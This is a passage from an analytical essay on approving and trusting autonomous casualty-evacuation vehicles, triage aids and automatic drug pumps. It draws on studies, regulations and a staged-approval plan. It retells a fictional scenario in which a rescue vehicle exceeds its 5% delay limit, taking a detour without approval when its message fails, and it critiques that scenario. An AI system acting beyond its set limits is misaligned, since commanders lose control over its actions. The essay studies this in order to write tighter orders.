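The first two aids are equally accurate, but one of them is useless. The cautious aid is the least accurate of the three, but it is the best when the medic has plenty of time. When there is time for only 12 checks, its false alarms use up most of the medic's effort, and the medic reaches more than twice as many dying people with the selective aid. The right choice depends on how many medics there are, which an official can't know in advance.

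If the software produces probabilities, someone also has to decide how high a probability should trigger an alert. When medics have time to spare, the aid should flag a casualty if the probability of a dangerous wound exceeds *c*/(*c* + *m*), where *c* is how bad an unnecessary check is and *m* is how bad it is to miss the wound. If a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the threshold is 1 in 20, and most alerts may well be false. Deciding how much worse a miss is requires medical and moral judgement, much like the choices behind value-aligned triage algorithms, so it shouldn't be left to the programmers.

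All these figures also depend on who plays the casualty. A photograph published with *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Flacks, 2026) shows a ground robot that has found a volunteer at a March 2026 workshop. Volunteers can wear fake blood, but their hearts beat normally. A camera that reads the pulse from skin colour could fail on a soldier in shock, who may be pale and cold, with a fast, weak pulse. A mannequin has no blood under its skin. Researchers could run a more realistic test by pointing the same sensors at patients arriving in a trauma centre, withholding the results from the doctors, and later comparing them with readings from the hospital's monitors.

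### Machines that adjust the treatment

The US Navy's Automated Critical Care System, the under-stretcher unit that Ramiccio hoped would accompany casualties on uncrewed vehicles, was an early attempt to automate treatment as well as assessment. Such a device needs closed-loop control, in which it measures the patient, compares the reading with a target, adjusts the dose and measures again.

An automatic fluid pump might be set to a target mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg and give 5 millilitres of fluid a minute for every mmHg below that. At 55 mmHg it gives 50 millilitres a minute, and at 63 it gives 10. If the patient bleeds faster, the pump speeds up and partly makes up for the loss. The pressure on the screen may then look tolerable while the casualty bleeds and the fluid runs out. A medic watching several casualties needs to see the pump's flow rate as well as the pressure.

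Michael Pinsky and colleagues tested a more sophisticated version on pigs in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport of an animal hemorrhagic shock model* (2024). They injured the animals' livers, waited half an hour after blood pressure had fallen dangerously low, and then let an algorithm control fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. It kept all 12 pigs stable for about three hours, including four that travelled by road or air. This is close to what a casualty on an uncrewed vehicle would need. But with only 12 pigs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 26%. The scientists had also fitted the animals with working lines and sensors, which somebody would have to do for a soldier.

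The human evidence comes mainly from hospitals. In *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion in patients undergoing intermediate- to high-risk abdominal surgery* (2021), Alexandre Joosten and colleagues randomly assigned 30 patients to automatic or manual control of a blood-pressure drug. Patients on the automatic system had low blood pressure for 1.6% of the operation, compared with 15.4% for the others. Automatic systems are well suited to this kind of steady adjustment because they monitor the patient continuously. But these patients had an anaesthetist in the room and reliable monitoring, and a wounded soldier alone in a capsule would have neither.

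A closed-loop system also acts on its sensor's errors. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, are less accurate on dark skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues examined oximeter readings of 92–96%, an acceptable range. Blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of these readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A nurse might notice that such a patient looks unwell, but a ventilator that relied on the oximeter would not give more oxygen. An average accuracy figure could hide the difference between the two groups.

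Regulators can approve an automatic device that clinicians then decline to use. Sedasys gave patients a sedative during colonoscopies and cut the dose when it detected trouble with their breathing. American regulators approved it in 2013 after a trial with 1,000 patients. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. Cost and professional self-interest probably contributed to the low sales, along with distrust. An army medic has less reason than an anaesthetist to fear losing work to a machine.

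Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, describes a search for robots that would link up to drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs. DARPA's *Surgical* announces a competition, with $3.5 million in prizes, for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone. Both sources describe what DARPA wants and contain little information about what such machines can do yet.

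### How clinicians respond to alarms and advice

Hospital staff have used automatic monitors for decades, and many of the alarms are false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

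Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015). The more alarms a nurse had recently heard that needed no action, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Responding more slowly is sensible when a monitor is usually wrong, but it delays help for the patient whose alarm is real. The cautious aid in the example above, which raises four false alarms for every true one, could therefore lose some of its advantage even when the medic has time to check everyone.

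Clinicians' opinions of a machine's advice can differ from how they use it. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI. Yet wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. Medics who say they are sceptical of a triage aid may be misled by it as easily as those who say they trust it.

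Explaining an AI's advice seems to give users little protection when the advice is bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. Without AI help, they were right 73% of the time.

| Advice from the AI | Change in the clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
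| Good model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Good model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heat maps, like those Ahmad and colleagues offer to support trust in ATRACT. Heat maps for the biased models often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This should have warned the clinicians, but the heat maps did not help them by a statistically significant amount. Heat maps may be more useful to engineers and testers, who have time to investigate why a network responds to a raised hand, than to a medic with a few seconds to decide.

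Displaying the machine's confidence looks more promising, although some of the best evidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 pilots fly a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also better at judging when to ignore the aid. A medic could benefit similarly from a display that showed a 60% chance of severe bleeding and indicated that debris was blocking half the camera's view.

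The display would help only if its percentages were right, meaning that about 60 of every 100 casualties whom the software gives a 60% chance of severe bleeding are bleeding severely. The Bayesian network's probabilities started as words chosen by three experts, and a test on 20 volunteers and mannequins is far too small to check those probabilities.

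## Rules, testing and training that could justify approval

An official with good test results for a rescue robot still needs to know who may approve it and under which rule. The best-known American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It governs autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles that people steer remotely. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover an unarmed robot that carries casualties, even though a failure could kill the patient.

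### A directive for weapons

Parts of the directive would suit a rescue robot well. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developers. A weapon that can't finish its task within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. A rescue robot should have similar limits, but stopping is a much worse default for a robot carrying a bleeding casualty than for a weapon.

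The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Major Curtis Michael (2020) complained that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" and that jamming makes the meaning even less clear.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced one since.

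Updating the rules may not help with casualty care, because the debate is about weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets as well as the drone that hits them. Even that definition would not cover a triage algorithm that decides which casualty gets the last unit of blood.

The memorandum itself covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and some of its definitions are useful to testers. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. By these definitions, a robot that drives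 well through a radio blackout is reliable but temporarily uncontrollable.

Two recent policies could cause problems if officials applied them to medical machines without adjustment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 Pentagon policy under which AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. A company that thought its general-purpose model unfit to control a drug pump might have no contractual way to prevent that use. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That is a reasonable precaution in war, but a manufacturer that finds a dosing error may need to correct it within hours, so someone in government should have the authority to approve the correction at any hour.

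### Medical rules and the red cross

Army doctrine covers medical evacuation and casualty evacuation in separate manuals. An uncrewed vehicle with no attendant falls under the casualty evacuation manual, so a commander can use it without a medical review.

A device that treats the patient faces a much stricter test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves medical devices for stated uses, and approval of a pump for intensive care doesn't show that it is safe for someone alone in a capsule. In 2023 the FDA issued guidance asking developers of closed-loop devices to plan for sensor failures and define a fallback mode. In a hospital, the device can sound an alarm and hand control to a nurse, but in an uncrewed vehicle it needs another fallback, such as holding the last safe dose, and developers would have to show that this works.

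Triage software may also count as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals from sensors. Software that estimates breathing from a drone's radar is therefore unlikely to qualify.

Urgent military need can shorten the process. A 2017 law lets the Pentagon ask the FDA to speed up its review of products for troops. It also widened the military grounds for emergency authorisation, which the FDA used in 2018 to let American forces use French freeze-dried plasma. Emergency authorisation requires evidence that a product may be effective, a lower standard than for full approval. It would be better suited to a pump for casualties no medic can reach than to one meant to replace a medic.

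The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects vehicles that transport the wounded. Ukraine and Russia have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has signed but not ratified. The protocol defines medical transports as those assigned exclusively to medical purposes, permanently or temporarily, under a competent authority. Neither treaty requires a crew, so an uncrewed ambulance could qualify for protection.

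The robots in use in Ukraine might often fail to meet the condition of exclusive medical use, since the same machine may carry ammunition to the front and a casualty back. An army could perhaps reassign it to medical work for the return journey, but an enemy drone pilot would have trouble recognising the change. The casualty is still protected like any wounded soldier, though lawyers disagree about how much this restricts an attack on a vehicle that is itself a lawful target.

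Cameras are another problem for uncrewed aircraft. The Protocol forbids medical aircraft to collect or transmit intelligence, but allows them to carry equipment intended solely for navigation, communication or identification. An evacuation drone may therefore use video to find a landing place, but it could lose its protection if the same video feeds a shared map of enemy positions. Officials can avoid this by keeping an ambulance drone's video out of the targeting network, though the network would then lack some useful information.

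Britain has a broader rule, JSP 936, which its defence ministry published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for it. A British triage system would therefore have a senior officer responsible for it even though it isn't a weapon. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are similarly broad. Neither document sets an acceptable number of patient deaths for an evacuation vehicle. The NATO safe-ride group's condition on relative risk comes closer to setting one, although its comparison is unclear.

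None of these rules covers a complete system made up of a cargo robot, a stretcher and an automatic pump. An engineer can certify the driving, the FDA can approve the pump and a lawyer can advise on the use of the red cross emblem, but someone still has to decide whether a casualty should ride alone on the robot with the pump attached.

### Test results and their conditions

Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in use. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, argue that this scale is not enough for autonomy. Weight and power are easy to measure, but the quality of a machine's decisions depends on the information it receives and on circumstances that testers can't fully list. Autonomy also transfers authority from people to the machine, while NASA's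 scale assumes a human controller who has values and understands the context.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore propose a scale that rates readiness and trust separately. This is useful because medics may be unfamiliar with a well-tested rescue robot that they have to load, and soldiers may trust one that nobody has tested properly. Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish four groups whose trust matters: people who promote a technology, build and test it, operate it, or want its results. In casualty care, the last group should include the casualties.

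A certificate can go out of date when the design or the operating conditions change. NASA qualifies and certifies a design once, however many copies it builds, as long as the design doesn't change. A rescue robot's software may change every month, and so may the enemy's jammers. An approval should therefore specify the software version and the conditions it covers. For example, it might cover version 4 on dirt tracks of up to 15 kilometres, in any weather except snow, with radio gaps of up to ten minutes and one casualty lying flat. A commander could still send the robot through snow in an emergency, but would know that the tests didn't support doing so.

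The military's standard risk matrix also needs an addition, because it doesn't account for what happens to a casualty if no help comes. The matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, combines an accident's severity with its likelihood. Death counts as catastrophic, and a catastrophic accident that happens even occasionally gets the highest rating. A robot that loses one patient in four would therefore rate "high" in every situation, even when the patient would otherwise get no care. The matrix is still good at finding hazards that engineers should fix.

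The people who rely on the machine need to know about its failures, as the Patriot crews' ignorance of earlier misclassifications showed. A useful report would cover every dispatch, including trips the operators abandoned, and give the software version, the state of the radio link, the leg of the trip on which any failure happened and the patient's later condition. Armies may want to keep some of this from the enemy, but the commanders who send the robots still need to see it.

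### Measuring trust during trials

Testers can study the users and the machine in the same trials. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US Army laboratory did this with 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing. The systems were armed drones and four-legged robots with guns. At several events, the soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the system. At the force-on-force exercises, researchers lived alongside soldiers for a month and clipped cameras and microphones to their uniforms.

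The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from research on civilians or young personnel with little experience of soldiering. Its questions included whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found groups about following the plan, danger, and comparison with a soldier. A fourth group made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust but counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, and blamed some of the problem on confusing questions.

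They were right to report this, and an official should be wary of any programme that offers a single trust score as evidence. In the same trials, one live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers finished their practice with the armed robot because it malfunctioned. If soldiers trusted these machines less afterwards, they would be adjusting their trust to match the machines' reliability.

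Operators' behaviour is easier to judge if testers sometimes deliberately make the machine fail. For example, testers could have two operators each supervise 40 practice evacuations and put a fault, such as an out-of-date map, into ten of them.

| | Took over when the robot was going wrong | Took over when it was doing fine | All takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 8 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 17 of 40 |
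| Operator B | 4 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 17 of 40 |

Both operators took over equally often and might give the same answers on a questionnaire. But A can tell a good run from a bad one, while B is slightly more likely to interfere with a good one. B needs training or a better display. If most operators behave like B, the display is probably at fault.

### Training and permission to act

The US Air Force has a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with them will require new doctrine, training and permissions. These three remedies are also right for casualty care, although comfort is a doubtful goal there, because a medic ought to feel uncomfortable when a sensor has slipped. Doctrine can define what a rescue robot is for, training can show its users how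 it fails, and permissions settle who may send it without asking.

Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall argued that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the semi-autonomous aircraft that are to fly with crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A simulator can show a medic more failures in an afternoon than real use would in a year, if its designers include them. An exercise in which the robot always arrives would teach medics to overestimate its reliability.

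Training also has to change as the machine does. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends "stackable" certificates, which people can collect to build their skills in AI. Medics could earn one for a particular triage aid and renew it after a major software change. General lessons about AI may help less, since in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice.

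Air Force officials disagree somewhat about how well users need to understand the machine. Major General Luke Cropsey, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours starting with narrow uses, where people have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, told a conference that trust should rest on leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone, MeriTalk reported. Cropsey's approach suits a choice of route, which an officer can check against a map, but for a drug dose the officer would have to rely on an institution with the qualities Chapa describes, and on a doctor within it.

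The Pentagon is also creating organisations and careers for people who work with robots. A memo of 30 November set deadlines for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027, and for guidance to the armed services on career fields in robotics, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Specialist robot operators would help with rescue as well as combat. But the command's stated mission focuses on combat power and "winning the cost exchange", so medical authorities would be wise to seek an early role in its decisions on evacuation.

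### A route and a fallen tree

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine how a commander could give a rescue robot its orders. They base the idea on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, but lets them work out how. In their scenario, a soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. The missile threat rules out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle.

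The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

At first the limits work well. The vehicle is raising dust, so it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this too, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

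Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the quality armies want in a good subordinate. The decision was sensible, because a 7% detour adds about four minutes to an hour's journey and waiting for a reply could easily have taken longer. But the order did not say what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle relied on the commander's general intent to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. That intent could also justify a 70% detour.

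The 5% limit is also ambiguous. If it applies to each change separately, ten delays of 4% would add 40% to the journey without triggering a request. The order covers the vehicle's delay and exposure, but not what to do if the casualty gets worse on the way. A medic could help the commander write a fuller order, such as this invented example.

| Event | The vehicle may act alone | It must ask | If nobody answers |
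|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, added up over the whole journey | Up to 5% | Above 5% | Accept up to 20%, then head for the nearest aid post |
| An enemy drone appears | Take cover on the route | Before leaving the route | Keep moving if there is no cover |
| The casualty starts bleeding again | Alert the medic at once | Before taking an exposed route | Take the fastest passable route |

Hepworth and colleagues cite an earlier proposal for "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say in advance what treatment they want. The last column of the table likewise lets a person make the hard choice before the link fails. Testers can then block the track, cut the radio and check whether the vehicle follows the order.

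The story is fictional, and its vehicle has already passed training and certification. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust its commander in return, but argue that the commander's confidence in it, within set limits, may be enough. They would also give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is fit to do. A robot's rank would have to depend on its record, as a soldier's does, and the army would have to be willing to demote it.

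### A staged approval

The following plan illustrates how approval in stages could work for a hypothetical evacuation vehicle. No armed force has adopted the plan. Like the earlier comparison of expected deaths, it assumes that a casualty has a 20% chance of surviving if everyone waits and an 80% chance once delivered, and dies if the vehicle fails.

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | What would reverse it |
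|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplies | Engineers' tests of brakes, steering and behaviour when the link fails | An injury to loaders or bystanders from an unexplained fault |
| 2. Mannequins | 100 supply trips on similar routes, with every failure recorded | Jolts, heat or noise above limits set by doctors |
| 3. Casualties with no other way out | 40 mannequin trips, with completion plausibly above 25% even at the low end | Completion near or below 25%, or a treatable death whose cause nobody has fixed |
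| 4. Wider use, where a crew could go but would be in serious danger | Outcomes for 30 delivered casualties, and fewer expected deaths than with a crew | Five failures in ten trips, or a major software change without new tests |

The vehicle does as well as waiting if it completes 25% of trips, the threshold in stage 3, because 80% of 25% is 20%. If it completed 34 of 40 mannequin trips, or 85%, its true completion rate would plausibly lie between 70% and 94%. Even 70% is well above the threshold, so this result would be enough for casualties with no other way out. It would not be enough to replace a crew on a quiet route, where each member's risk is 1%, because the vehicle would need to complete 82.5% of trips and its true rate could be lower.

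Stage 3 shows how patients fare alone, which tests on mannequins can't. Suppose 24 of the first 30 casualties delivered survive. The true survival rate could then be from about 61% to 92%. If completion and survival are both at the low end of their ranges, the vehicle would save 43% of casualties, which means 0.57 expected deaths per mission. A crewed rescue with an 8% risk to each of four crew members would mean 0.62 expected deaths among crew and casualty, so the official could approve the vehicle for routes about that dangerous. The casualty's chance of survival might still be much lower than the 70% a crew would offer, and the official should tell the troops so. The 30 casualties may also have been unusually hardy, since they had survived the wait.

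A rule for ending wider use has to be sensitive to a real decline in performance but not to bad luck. If the army ended wider use after three failures in any ten trips, a vehicle that still completed 85% of its trips would trigger the rule 18% of the time. With a threshold of five failures, this would happen only about 1% of the time, and a vehicle whose completion rate had fallen to 40% would still trigger the rule 83% of the time. The count should include supply trips on the same routes, so that the army can detect a new jammer before patients die because of it.

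A vehicle that completes 40% of its trips should go back to stage 3 and stay in service there, because it is now worse than a crew at 8% risk but still saves more people than waiting does. Commanders would also need authority to stop using it at once, without waiting for ten trips, if they knew of a local danger.

Different people make the decisions at different stages. A test director runs the first two stages with a commander's help. In stage 3, the commander decides on each trip, asking a medic if there is time, and Ramiccio's six questions could serve as the form they fill in afterwards. A senior official approves the start of stage 4 and publishes the conditions. The war college officers trusted regulated systems more, regardless of who regulated them, so this approval would probably raise trust by itself. It is therefore important to withdraw the approval visibly when the evidence changes.

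### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection is that people will die while officials run tests with mannequins. CSIS argues that for autonomy in war generally, "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from its machines in the meantime. The argument is stronger for rescue, where delay harms an army's own wounded. An article in War on the Rocks adds that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, they will probably invest in ways to assign blame rather than ways to win.

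Figures for the invented vehicle support the objection. Suppose that ten casualties a month have no other way out and the mannequin trials take three months. If the vehicle completes 85% of its trips, 68 of every 100 such casualties would survive, compared with 20 without it, so waiting for the trials would lead to about 14 more deaths. If it completes only 10%, using it for those three months would lead to about four more deaths than waiting. An official who thought there was even a one-in-four chance that the vehicle would complete 85% of its trips rather than 10% should prefer immediate use to a three-month wait.

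The official could also start with a shorter test. Ten mannequin trips might take a week, and about one person would die because of the delay. If the vehicle completed six of the ten, the low end of the plausible range for its success rate would already be just above 25%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 85% would complete at least six trips 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would almost never do so. The official should therefore cut the 40 trips before stage 3 to ten and finish the other 30 while the vehicle is carrying casualties who would otherwise be left behind.

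Delaying approval is justified only while someone is using the time to learn something that could change the decision. A week of trials meets that test, but three months of waiting for signatures on a draft policy does not. Learning can also stop after a fast approval. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for a move from "deliberate experimentation" to wide operational use, and a force that stopped recording failures when it made that move would lose the evidence it needed to reverse a mistake.

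The case for quick approval is weaker when a machine would replace care the casualty is already getting. A soldier alone in a trench has little to lose from an imperfect pump, but one with a medic could lose a great deal if the pump takes the medic's place. A pump that lets the medic leave should therefore have to pass the longer trial first.
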